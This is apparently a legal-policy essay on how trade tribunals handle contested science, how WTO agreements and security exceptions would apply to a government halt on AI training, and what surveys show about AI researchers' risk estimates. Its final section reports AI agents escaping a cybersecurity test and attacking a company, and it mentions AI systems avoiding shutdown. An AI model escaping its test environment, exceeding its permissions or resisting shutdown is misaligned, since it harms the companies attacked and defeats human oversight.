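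The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025) does not cite the 2008 report in the arbitrators' own analysis of the science. The arbitrators' criteria are similar to the Appellate Body's, as Howe and colleagues say, but they came from the wording of the TCA, from a United Nations code on responsible fishing and from points on which the two sides agreed. On other issues, the arbitrators saw no need to decide whether the WTO's approach to the burden of proof applied, and they did not find its necessity test particularly helpful for judging proportionality. The ruling therefore shows that another tribunal reached a similar standard, but it supports the 2008 test less strongly than an express adoption would have.

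### What makes advice scientific, and what makes it the best

The UK asked the tribunal not to define "scientific advice", but the arbitrators thought some precision was necessary. They held that advice must be objective, transparent, based on evidence and methodologically rigorous within a scientific discipline. By "transparent" they meant that others can scrutinise and corroborate it. These criteria concern how the advisers worked and do not include how many scientists share their conclusion.

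"Best" requires comparing advice only with other available advice, not with what scientists could offer in a perfect world. A government may still have to look beyond the reports it already has, because the arbitrators counted advice as available if the government could reasonably have obtained it when it made the decision.

A complaining government can attack the advice in two ways. It can produce better advice, or stronger evidence that would have led to better advice. It can also argue that the advice is too flawed to count as the best, whatever the alternatives. The UK claimed that the EU had to put forward competing science, but the arbitrators disagreed. The EU could criticise the British model of the North Sea without building its own, but it had to show that the faults were very clear and that they mattered.

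Both sides accepted that a measure can be "based on" the advice without conforming to it. There must be a "rational or objective relationship" between the two, a phrase that also appears in WTO rulings. The TCA's standard of review, like that in the WTO's procedural treaty, calls for an objective assessment of the facts. The arbitrators said they would not resolve scientific controversies or offer their own advice, but would check whether the advice was scientific and whether it supported the ban.

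### The EU's attack on the ecosystem model

The British government relied on advice from three public bodies, Natural England, Cefas and the Joint Nature Conservation Committee. The EU challenged a computer model that predicted what would happen to the rest of the North Sea's wildlife if fishing stopped. It did not dispute the part of the advice that reviewed published research on sandeel and their predators.

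The model, built with a system called Ecopath with Ecosim, represents an ecosystem as groups of species that eat one another. Its developers spent six years on the North Sea version and published it in 2007 after peer review. A working group of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), the scientific body that advises both sides on fish quotas, approved an updated version in 2015. The three British bodies then added data up to 2020 and simulated different levels of sandeel fishing.

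To find out which simulation matched a closure of UK waters, they estimated that an average of 58 per cent of the North Sea catch came from those waters between 2003 and 2020. In the matching simulation, the total weight of seabirds in the North Sea rose by 7 per cent in about ten years.

The EU's most concrete objection was that the 58 per cent figure left out Norwegian catches. Suppose EU and British boats catch 100 tonnes, 58 of them in UK waters, and Norwegian boats catch another 50 tonnes elsewhere. The share from UK waters is then 39 per cent, which is the figure the EU proposed. The UK replied that nobody had published where the Norwegians fished, so the EU was assuming that none of their catch came from UK waters. It added that its advisers had also reported results for a share of 38 per cent, at which the predicted gain in seabirds falls from 7 to about 4 per cent.

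The arbitrators could not tell how the EU had reached 39 per cent, or why the British advisers had not used other ICES data that included Norway. They concluded that the advisers had probably overestimated the benefit and could have used a more rigorous method, but they did not consider the error serious enough, on its own, to disqualify the advice.

The EU's other objections concerned what the model left out:

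- **The age of the sandeel.** The model treated all sandeel as one group. The EU argued that kittiwakes feeding chicks take young sandeel, while the boats catch older ones, so a ban would help the birds less than predicted. The arbitrators found that some evidence pointed the other way, and that the data did not exist in a form the modellers could reasonably have used.
- **The kinds of seabird.** The model distinguished diving birds from birds that feed at the surface, but the advisers had added the results together. The arbitrators found this hard to understand. It did not change the predicted total, however.
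- **The location of the predators.** The model spread predators evenly across the North Sea, which the EU considered probably the most important flaw. An add-on called Ecospace, available since 2013, can represent where animals live and boats fish. The EU had not shown that the necessary data existed for the North Sea.
- **Fishing pressure.** The model assumed constant fishing until 2100, although since 2011 managers have cut catches when stocks are low. The UK called this a standard convention for comparing scenarios, and the EU did not prove that it was a flaw.

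The arbitrators concluded that these flaws, taken together, did not make the advice unscientific. They observed that one can always find fault with an ecosystem model, and that advisers generally use such models alongside other evidence. The published research pointed in the same direction as the simulations. The arbitrators did not decide whether the English advice would have passed without the model.

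This was more forgiving than the WTO's treatment of Australia's apple assessment. But in the apple case, a modest exaggeration could decide whether Australia restricted the apples at all, while the TCA sets no minimum benefit for a conservation measure. Seabirds would gain from the closure whether the right figure was 4 or 7 per cent.

The burden of proof also helped the UK. Several times the arbitrators said they lacked the information to judge how an alleged flaw affected the results, and each time the objection failed. The EU had offered neither a competing body of evidence nor an expert witness. The arbitrators stressed that it did not have to, but a complainant that only lists flaws takes a considerable risk when nobody can measure their effect.

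### Did the advice justify closing all the waters?

The EU also made a second argument, which did not depend on the model. It said that a ban helps only where boats have depleted the sandeel locally and predators cannot feed elsewhere. In its view, only kittiwakes with chicks could not feed elsewhere, because they must stay near their nests. The advice would then justify closing only the waters around the colonies.

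Scotland had relied on a separate review of the research, not the model, and the EU accepted that review as the best available advice. For Scottish waters, the parties therefore disputed only whether the closure followed from the science. The arbitrators considered the science broader than the EU suggested, because the review also covered other seabirds that depend heavily on sandeel, the diet of seals and porpoises, and the benefit to birds outside the breeding season. They found an objective relationship between the review and the closure, despite the considerable uncertainty acknowledged in the review.

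For English waters, the UK could also cite ICES, which had explained in November 2023 that its quota advice covers whole fish stocks and cannot account for what seabirds need at individual feeding grounds. ICES left those needs to national rules. It had also suggested studying how to target closures for the most benefit at the least cost. The two sides drew different conclusions from this about how large a closure should be. The arbitrators held that the ministers' conclusion was reasonable, without deciding which side's reading was better.

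### The role of precaution

The TCA defines a precautionary approach to fisheries, under which a lack of adequate scientific information does not justify putting off conservation measures. The EU said that a government could use this approach only when the best available advice left uncertainty, and not to make up for advice it had failed to obtain. The UK argued that precaution could justify a measure even if the scientific information was inadequate, but conceded that a government could not invoke precaution in good faith after deciding not to seek readily available information.

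The arbitrators agreed that precaution can apply where the science is uncertain or insufficient. They did not decide whether it can justify a measure that is not based on the best available advice, because the British advice had met that standard. Precaution still had some influence on the result, since both sets of ministers had cited it as a reason to act on uncertain predictions, and the arbitrators mentioned it when they upheld the link between the Scottish advice and the closure.

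Howe and colleagues read the ruling as affirming that states have a duty to act where there is a plausible risk to conservation. The arbitrators' discussion of precaution does not support a reading that strong, because they described when a government may use the precautionary approach but did not require its use.

### Why the English ban failed anyway

The arbitrators unanimously dismissed the EU's science claim, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025). They also rejected the discrimination claim, but they found that the UK had closed English waters without having regard to the principle of proportionality.

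The duty to "have regard" to this principle is weaker than a duty to comply with it. Before deciding, a government must consider how far a measure reflects the principle and engage with the answer, but it may still go ahead for other reasons. The benefits need not exceed the costs, partly because there is no common unit for seabirds and lost income. The arbitrators therefore checked whether the ministers had left out any important consideration, rather than weighing the benefits and costs themselves.

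Until 30 June 2026, the UK-EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement (TCA) gave each side's boats full access to the other's waters for listed stocks, including sandeel, to give the fishing industry a period of stability after Brexit. Before the closure of the sandeel fishery, British ministers had considered the fleet's losses, and their officials had valued the EU's annual sandeel landings at £41.2 million. But the arbitrators found no evidence in the decision papers that anyone had properly considered the EU's right of access during this period. They treated that right as separate from the fleet's financial losses, because both sides benefit when they can rely on what they have agreed. They also found no analysis of why the closure had to start urgently, before the period ended.

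The same claim failed against Scotland's ban. The Scottish government's consultation papers had mentioned the adjustment period and compared a full closure with partial, seasonal and voluntary ones. Its officials had also estimated a much lower cost to EU vessels, between £3.1 million and £4 million a year.

The government could repair the defect in the English decision without new science. On 25 June 2025 it announced that it had completed a new decision-making process and would keep the ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Sandeels and Sovereignty*. Guzman had predicted this pattern for health measures. The English ban shows that officials planning a costly precautionary measure still have to record how it affects other countries' rights and why it cannot wait, even when the science is good enough.

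### Mexico's corn measures

Mexico's case failed at an earlier stage. A presidential decree of February 2023 banned genetically engineered corn from tortillas and the dough used to make them, and required government agencies to replace it gradually in other foods and animal feed. The United States, which supplies most of Mexico's imported corn, complained under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement. The agreement's chapter on health measures closely resembles the SPS Agreement and requires a government to base a measure on international standards or a risk assessment.

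Mexico relied largely on research that its national science council had collected. Some studies concerned the insecticidal proteins that many engineered varieties produce. Others concerned residues of glyphosate, a weedkiller that farmers spray on varieties engineered to tolerate it, or the spread of engineered genes into Mexico's native corn. Most food-safety regulators that have assessed the approved varieties consider them as safe to eat as ordinary corn. Mexico answered that those assessments did not reflect its situation, because Mexicans eat far more corn than most people, much of it with little processing.

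In its final report of 20 December 2024, the panel upheld all seven American claims and found that the collected research did not amount to a risk assessment. A study that reports damage in laboratory animals may identify a hazard, but an assessor still has to compare it with the contrary evidence and work out what it means for people who eat the corn. Mexico's argument about diet made this step more important, since unusually high consumption is a reason to measure exposure in Mexico rather than a substitute for measuring it.

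The panel thus treated the dissenting studies much as the general cancer studies were treated in *EC – Hormones*. A government cannot satisfy the duty to assess a risk by submitting a collection of papers, even good ones, so the panel did not need to find that the dissenting scientists were disreputable. Mexico also argued that it was protecting native corn and the rights of Indigenous communities, but the panel did not accept that these aims excused the measures. It recognised that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested that Mexico pursue them through a proper risk assessment.

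Mexico disagreed with the ruling but complied. In February 2025 its economy ministry declared the disputed provisions without effect. The following month Mexico amended its constitution to prohibit planting genetically engineered corn. The amendment protects native varieties from engineered crops grown nearby but does not restrict the import trade that the United States had defended.

### "Best available" compared with "qualified and respected"

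The International Court of Justice used another approach in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), which the UK cited when it asked the sandeel tribunal not to define science. Japan had issued permits to kill whales under a treaty that allows this "for purposes of scientific research". The court declined to define scientific research, and accepted that Japan's programme could broadly count as such. It then asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and found that they were not. For example, Japan had given little thought to methods that did not kill whales, and had not adequately explained the number it planned to kill. The court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four.

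| Ruling | What the government needed | What the tribunal checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Continued Suspension* (WTO, 2008) | A risk assessment, which may rest on a minority view from a qualified and respected source | The source, the reasoning and the link to the measure | No finding on whether the ban was lawful |
| *UK–Sandeel* (2025) | The best scientific advice it could reasonably obtain | Whether flaws in the advice were material, and whether the advice supported the ban | The science passed, but the English ban failed on proportionality |
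| Mexico's corn measures (2024) | International standards or a risk assessment | Whether the collected research amounted to an assessment | Mexico lost |
| *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) | A programme "for purposes of scientific research" | Whether its design and conduct were reasonable for its stated aims | Japan lost |

None of these tribunals decided whether a government may follow a minority of scientists against the rest. The UK came closest to winning on contested science, but that dispute was about how well its official advisers had built a model, and the EU never claimed that most marine scientists opposed those advisers.

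The TCA's standard is probably harder for a dissenting view to meet than the WTO's. Under the 2008 test, the two unknown vets' feeding trial of the fungicide on grapes can support a ban if it is reputable, even if toxicologists' larger trials found no harm. If the government instead needed the best available advice, the exporting country could argue that the larger trials were better. The tribunal would then have to rank the two bodies of work, which comes close to deciding who is right. The TCA also says the advice should come principally from ICES. A dissenter who contradicted ICES would therefore start at a disadvantage, although both sides agreed that a government may use other scientific bodies.

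However, the "best" advice can rest on a minority view. A chemist who discovers that every earlier safety study used an inadequate instrument may be alone in her field, but advice that takes account of her discovery is better than advice that ignores it, and would rank higher on the arbitrators' criteria of objectivity, transparency, evidence and rigour.

The TCA's standard also offers more protection against a government relying on an expert who is willing to say what it wants. A government that commissions one alarming report and stops there has not obtained the best available advice if it could have obtained a fuller review. A WTO panel can object to this only when it examines the government's reasoning.

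## Which trade rules could reach a halt on AI training?

The SPS Agreement does not cover artificial intelligence, so a government that halted AI training because of a minority scientific view could invoke the 2008 test only by analogy. It might never need to, because trade law has few rules about a country that only stops companies from training models on its own territory. Other WTO agreements matter if the country also shuts out models trained abroad, or stops selling chips and computing power to foreigners. The GATT, one of these agreements, has its own health exception, and in 2001 the Appellate Body held that governments may rely on minority science under that exception too.

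### Why the SPS Agreement does not cover AI

Annex A(1) of the SPS Agreement defines a health measure by the danger it addresses. As Stanton, in *The SPS Agreement*, lays out the definition, a measure qualifies if it protects:

- people or animals from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease organisms in food, drink or feed
- people from diseases that plants or animals carry
- animals or plants from pests and diseases
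- a country's territory from other damage by pests

A measure against any other danger falls outside the agreement, however many lives are at stake.

A government might halt training because it fears that a model will help someone build a pandemic virus. That fear concerns disease, but the halt would restrict software, which is not a food, a pest or a carrier of disease. A panel would have to read the definition very broadly to include such a restriction.

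The government would therefore not need a risk assessment under Article 5.1, but it also could not take a provisional measure under Article 5.7. Article 1.4 of the SPS Agreement preserves members' rights under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) for measures that the SPS Agreement does not cover. The TBT Agreement covers technical rules for products, the GATT covers goods in general, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. Which of them applies depends on what the halt forbids.

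| | Ban on training at home | Ban on models trained abroad | Ban on exporting chips or renting out computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GATT | Does not apply | Applies to models sold inside goods | Applies to chips |
| TBT Agreement | Does not apply | Applies if the law sets product characteristics | Probably does not apply |
| GATS | May apply if the ban stops a foreign-owned supplier | Applies in sectors the government has opened | Hardly applies to rentals by domestic companies to customers abroad |

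### A ban on training at home

Developers train a model by running a very large computation over data to set its parameters. A law against training runs above a certain size regulates production. Article XI of the GATT prohibits bans and quotas on imports and exports, but it does not oblige a country to produce anything. A country that closes its coal mines will have no coal to export, but it has not banned exports. Article III requires a government to treat imported goods no worse than domestic ones, and a domestic halt puts only domestic producers at a disadvantage.

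The GATS reaches a little further, because it also protects foreign companies that supply services through a local branch, and it counts producing a service as part of supplying it. If a Canadian company ran a data centre in France and trained models to order for French banks, a French halt would stop it from selling that service. Canada could then complain if France had promised market access in that sector. Canada's claim would be weaker if the company trained models only for its own use, because it would not yet be selling a service to anyone.

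If a government used licences instead of a ban, the WTO's rules on domestic regulation of services might also apply. But the World Economic Forum (2026) points out that these rules mainly concern transparency and fair procedure and do not guide the substance of regulation.

Some halts are not trade measures. WTO rules bind governments, so a company that pauses training on its own initiative cannot break them. Governments could also agree to stop training at home without restricting imports or exports. Trade law becomes relevant once they restrict trade with countries that refuse to join.

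### A ban on models trained abroad

Companies could respond to a domestic halt by training their models in another country and selling them in the home market. To prevent this, a government would have to ban those models, whether they arrive inside products or run on foreign servers that customers use over the internet.

A robot with a model installed is a good, while answers from a foreign server are probably a service. A model that a customer downloads is harder to classify. WTO members have discussed electronic commerce for 25 years without settling where digital products belong, according to IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence*. (IISD is a research institute on sustainable development.)

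#### Models inside goods

The nearest precedent for goods is *EC – Asbestos* (2001). In 1996 France banned asbestos and products containing it, with temporary exceptions where no safer substitute was available. Canada, which exported chrysotile asbestos, challenged the ban, and the EC defended it.

Because France had banned both domestic and foreign asbestos, the tribunals examined the ban under Article III rather than as an import ban under Article XI. They had to decide whether chrysotile asbestos was "like" the substitute fibres that France still allowed. If it was, France was treating an imported product worse than its domestic equivalent. The panel found the fibres "like" and considered the health risk irrelevant to that question. The WTO Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding because a fibre that causes cancer differs physically from one that does not, and consumers probably care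 about the difference. Canada had offered no evidence about consumers, so it had failed to show a breach.

The same test would apply to a law that bans large models and allows small ones. An exporter would argue that the two compete for the same customers and perform similar tasks. The government would answer that large models are dangerous. That answer worked for asbestos because nobody on the appeal doubted that chrysotile causes cancer. One of the three judges relied on this "undisputed" danger in wanting to declare the fibres unlike without any evidence about consumers. A disputed danger would help the government less at this stage, so the government would probably need the health exception. It would certainly need an exception if it banned only foreign models, since that is an import ban under Article XI.

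The ruling also shows when the TBT Agreement applies. The agreement covers technical regulations, which are mandatory documents that lay down product characteristics or related production methods. The Appellate Body said that a ban on raw asbestos fibres alone might not qualify, because it would prescribe no characteristics for the fibres. But France had also banned products containing asbestos, which amounts to requiring every product to be asbestos-free, so the TBT Agreement covered the decree as a whole.

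On that reasoning, a plain ban on large models might fall outside the TBT Agreement. A law banning phones, cars and robots that contain a model trained with more than a stated amount of computation looks more like the French rule on products. Even then, lawyers could dispute whether the amount of computation is a characteristic of the product, since it describes how the model was made.

If the agreement applies, Article 2.2 prohibits restricting trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not fulfilling it. Health, safety and national security are legitimate objectives, and available scientific and technical information is relevant to judging the risks. The complaining government must prove a breach. The Appellate Body did not rule on Canada's claims under this article because the panel had not examined them.

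Trade lawyers have given the TBT Agreement particular attention. *From Transparency to Standards* (Azevedo, 2025) examines how it can address the problems that arise as governments adopt more and more AI regulations. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) tests the European Union's AI Act against both agreements. The Act mostly regulates AI systems that companies sell or use in Europe, so it resembles a ban on foreign models more than a ban on training.

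#### Models served from abroad

Article XVI of the GATS requires a government to grant market access only in the service sectors it has listed in its schedule of commitments. Most members wrote their schedules in the 1990s, and they may have promised more than they realised. The United States had listed "other recreational services" and argued that it had never meant to include gambling. The tribunals in *US – Gambling* (2005) held that this covered gambling, so Antigua could challenge three federal laws against remote betting.

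Article XVI prohibits limits on the number of suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas". The United States argued that a total ban contains no number and so cannot be a quota. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed and treated the ban as a quota of zero. The panel had pointed out that otherwise the rule would not cover a law prohibiting all foreign services, because the law would contain no number.

Irwin and Weiler (2008) acknowledge in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services (DS 285)* that the ruling remains controversial. A quota normally limits something the government permits, while a ban on a dangerous activity looks more like ordinary regulation. The ruling also makes the GATS stricter than the GATT. France's ban on asbestos would have broken Article III of the GATT only if it had treated imports worse than like domestic products, but a ban on a service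 can break Article XVI of the GATS even if it applies equally to domestic and foreign suppliers.

A government that banned all AI services from abroad would therefore break any full commitment it had made for that sector. It is less clear whether a ban on large models would do so, because foreign companies could still offer smaller ones. Such a ban might count as a rule about the quality of a service, and the Appellate Body declined to say how to distinguish quantitative limits from qualitative ones.

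It is also uncertain which old commitments cover AI. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, an article in the *Yale Journal of International Law*, argues that the GATS and the GATT do not account for the new conditions AI creates. But the WTO ruling against American gambling laws suggests that a government cannot escape a commitment by saying it never had the new service in mind.

### Paragraph 178 of the asbestos ruling

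Article XX(b) of the GATT allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", even if they break the agreement's other rules. Unlike the SPS Agreement, it doesn't list the dangers it covers, so a government could invoke it to defend a measure meant to prevent a fatal accident or attack involving AI. The panel in *EC – Asbestos* upheld the French asbestos ban under this exception. Canada appealed that finding too, so the Appellate Body ruled on it even though it had already found no breach of Article III.

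Canada argued that when scientific evidence conflicts, a panel must decide where the greater weight lies. The Appellate Body rejected this in paragraph 178. It quoted its rule on minority scientific opinion from *EC – Hormones* and held that the same rule applies under Article XX(b). A government setting health policy need not automatically follow the majority of scientists, so a panel need not decide the case on the "preponderant" weight of the evidence.

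This passage is the closest legal connection between minority science and AI, because it applies the rule outside the treaty on food and pests. It is also in one way broader than the original 1998 rule, which concerned only the link between a measure and its risk assessment. Here the Appellate Body extended the rule to how a panel weighs evidence, and did not limit it to life-threatening or imminent dangers.

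But France did not need a minority view to win. All four of the panel's experts agreed that chrysotile endangers health, and international bodies had classed it as a carcinogen since 1977. The cancers it causes are nearly always fatal. A WWF spokesperson quoted by the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat called the evidence for the ban overwhelming but still welcomed the guidance for cases where scientists disagree. The outcome did not depend on that guidance, so a later panel could follow it but would not know how far it extends.

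The rule probably also extends to services. Article XIV(b) of the GATS uses the same words as Article XX(b) for measures that protect life and health, and in *US – Gambling* the Appellate Body found earlier decisions under Article XX relevant to Article XIV. But that case concerned the clause on public morals and public order, and the Appellate Body did not discuss minority science.

### What a government has to prove under the health exception

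Under the SPS Agreement, the complaining government has to make its case first. Under Article XX(b), once the complainant has shown a breach of another GATT rule, the defending government has to show that its measure qualifies for the exception. A government relying on Article XX(b) to defend a measure based on a contested warning would therefore start at a disadvantage that the EC did not have in the hormones dispute.

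A government defending a halt under Article XX(b) would not need a formal risk assessment. When Canada complained that nobody had quantified the risk from chrysotile cement, the Appellate Body replied that a government may describe a risk in qualitative terms. The government could therefore skip the steps that defeated Australia's apple assessment, such as multiplying estimated probabilities. But it would still have to persuade the panel that the danger exists. The asbestos panel accepted evidence that "tends to show" a risk, and then found that the experts had confirmed it. Article XX(b) has no counterpart to Article 5.7, so a government that admits its evidence is insufficient could not fall back on a separate provision.

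The measure must also be necessary. A panel considers how important the protected interest is, how much the measure contributes to protecting it, and how far it restricts trade. The Appellate Body described a necessary measure as much closer to "indispensable" than to merely "making a contribution". It also said that the more important the interest, the more easily a panel can accept a measure as necessary, and it treated human life as an interest of the highest importance.

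The panel then compares the measure with less restrictive alternatives. The complainant has to propose them, and the government only has to explain why those alternatives would not work or are not reasonably available. Canada proposed "controlled use", under which people would keep handling asbestos subject to safety rules. The Appellate Body rejected this because France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, and the evidence showed that a significant risk could remain even under careful controls. Builders and people doing home repairs were especially unlikely to follow the safety rules.

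An exporter of AI models would probably propose safety testing instead of a ban. The government could use France's answer only if it had a similar aim and could show that testing left too much of the danger. The exporter could not win by arguing that the government should have negotiated a treaty first. In *US – Gambling*, the panel faulted the United States for refusing to consult Antigua, but the Appellate Body held that consultations are not an alternative measure because their outcome is uncertain.

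Even a necessary measure fails if a government applies it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or disguises a restriction on trade. The United States showed that its gambling laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order. It still lost in part, because it could not show that the same prohibitions applied to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. A government that shut out foreign models while its own companies offered equally large ones would face the same objection.

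### A ban on exporting chips or renting out computing power

A government could also try to stop training in other countries by withholding what developers need for it. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which developers buy or rent in data centres.

Article XI of the GATT covers exports as well as imports, so a ban on exporting chips violates it unless an exception applies. Restrictive export licences can violate it too. China brought a WTO complaint against American controls on chip exports in December 2022. The TBT Agreement is less relevant, because an export ban does not prescribe product characteristics.

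A government could defend a ban on chip exports under the health exception, Article XX(b), by arguing that a model trained abroad might kill people at home. The article does not specify where the danger must arise. But the panel would ask how much the ban contributes to protecting life, which would depend on whether developers could buy similar chips elsewhere.

Trade law leaves governments much freer to restrict the rental of computing power than the export of chips. Article XI of the GATT generally prohibits restrictions on exports of goods, so a ban on selling chips abroad may violate it. The GATS has no equivalent rule for services. It protects foreign companies that sell services, so Brazil would have little to complain about under Article XVI of the GATS if the United States prohibited an American cloud company from renting machines in the United States to customers in Brazil. Brazil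 might have a claim if the data centre belonged to a Brazilian company.

### The security exceptions

A government may prefer to defend a halt on security grounds, because a panel would then examine its reasons less closely. Article XXI(b) of the GATT allows a member to take any action it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear materials, to arms or other goods that supply a military establishment, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Article XIV *bis* of the GATS contains a similar exception for services.

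*Russia – Traffic in Transit*, the 2019 ruling that panels can review this exception, came from a dispute over Russia blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory. No panel had interpreted Article XXI before, according to the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025). The panel accepted Russia's defence but held that a panel must decide, as a matter of objective fact, whether an emergency exists (WTO, *Russia*, 2019). An emergency means armed conflict or the threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough unless they also raise military concerns or concerns about law and public order.

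Once an emergency exists, the government's measure only has to be a plausible way of protecting its security interests, a standard the law firm Mayer Brown (2019) describes as relatively lax. A panel would not need to ask whether the scientists behind the measure were qualified and respected, or how many colleagues agreed with them.

A halt based on a scientific warning does not fit the security exception well. The government would have to take the measure during an emergency, and a warning that future models may be dangerous is about something that has not happened yet. The danger might also come from an accident in a friendly country's laboratory, without any tension between states. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no such emergency. Bot Populi's *What does trade have to do with AI regulation*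 calls the same exceptions in a draft agreement on electronic commerce "extremely limited".

A chip ban aimed at a rival's armed forces fits the security exception better, because the category for goods that supply a military establishment requires no emergency and covers indirect supply. A government would find it harder to use this category for a ban that also covered chips for hospitals and universities, unless it could link those sales to military use. The United States maintains that each member decides for itself what its security requires, so it would probably not accept a panel's ruling against such a ban.

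Article XXI(c) protects action a member takes under its United Nations Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. If the Security Council ordered a halt and required states to cut off chips to countries that ignored it, a government could comply without having to prove the scientific case to a WTO panel.

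## Is the case for a halt a minority view among AI experts?

Surveys suggest that most AI researchers take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, but only a minority want training to stop. A government that ordered a training halt would therefore have mainstream opinion behind part of its case and would need the rule on minority opinion for the rest. People who argue for a halt often combine four claims:

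- Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
- The chance that it will is more than negligible.
- AI systems will soon have the capabilities to cause one.
- Developers should stop training more powerful models.

Scientific evidence bears on the claims about possibility, probability and timing, because they concern risk. Whether training should stop also depends on how much risk a society will accept. Two researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent may still disagree about a halt, because one thinks new medicines are worth that risk and the other does not. The SPS Agreement leaves this kind of choice to governments, and AI researchers have no special expertise in making it.

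### The chance of a catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. About 10 per cent replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the group analysed 1,580 responses.

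The survey asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers answered this question, giving a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the 2024 round, the median rose to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. The means are higher than the medians because some people gave very high figures. The survey also used two other versions of the question. Of the 1,489 people who answered at least one of the three, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

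The quoted question covers more than extinction and sets no deadline. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). A respondent who answered 10 per cent to the quoted question was therefore making a weaker claim than Hubinger.

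*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports similar results for less extreme harms. It describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. But the study's examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause.

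Individual estimates of the risk range widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01 per cent, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of the highest estimates are conditional. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 per cent within three years, but only if governments do not regulate and developers do not agree to slow down. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, considers 10 per cent within a decade a reasonable estimate, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

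### How far to trust the percentages

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply, and those who did may be more worried about AI than the rest. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 round, the safety researcher Paul Christiano worked out how a reported share of 40 per cent could reflect a true share of 20 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the 51 per cent in the later results who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, their true share would be about 34 per cent, a large minority.

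AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that the bias is so large. The group's 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", it paid people to take part, and about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5 per cent, the same as the whole sample, so campaigners who rushed to take part cannot explain the result.

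That comparison also shows that an answer may rest on little study. Someone who has discussed the subject a few times at most can count as much toward the median as someone who has worked on it for years. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. This is one of the main arguments for expecting a loss of control. Like Dr Lucier's estimate in *EC – Hormones*, most survey answers have no specific study behind them. AI Impacts itself treats the answers as rough guesses that need more dedicated analysis.

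Selection can produce much larger distortions when people choose to attend an event or accept an interview. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate before the talks was 50.5 per cent, about three times the average among researchers in 2023. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with 12 current and former staff of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its own contacts and interviewed many members of safety teams.

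Sampling can also skew surveys in the other direction. The 2024 round probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can do. Such people would expect powerful systems sooner but might not expect them to be dangerous.

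### Are dangerous capabilities near?

Researchers agree less about timing, partly because their answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. In the 2024 round, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in 2016. But when AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. The 56-year gap is puzzling, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and nobody has fully explained it.

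An AI system can be dangerous long before it does everything better than people. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, got out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. AI systems can therefore already break into a company's computers. Experts disagree more about whether they could soon escape human control for good. Hubinger himself considers the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

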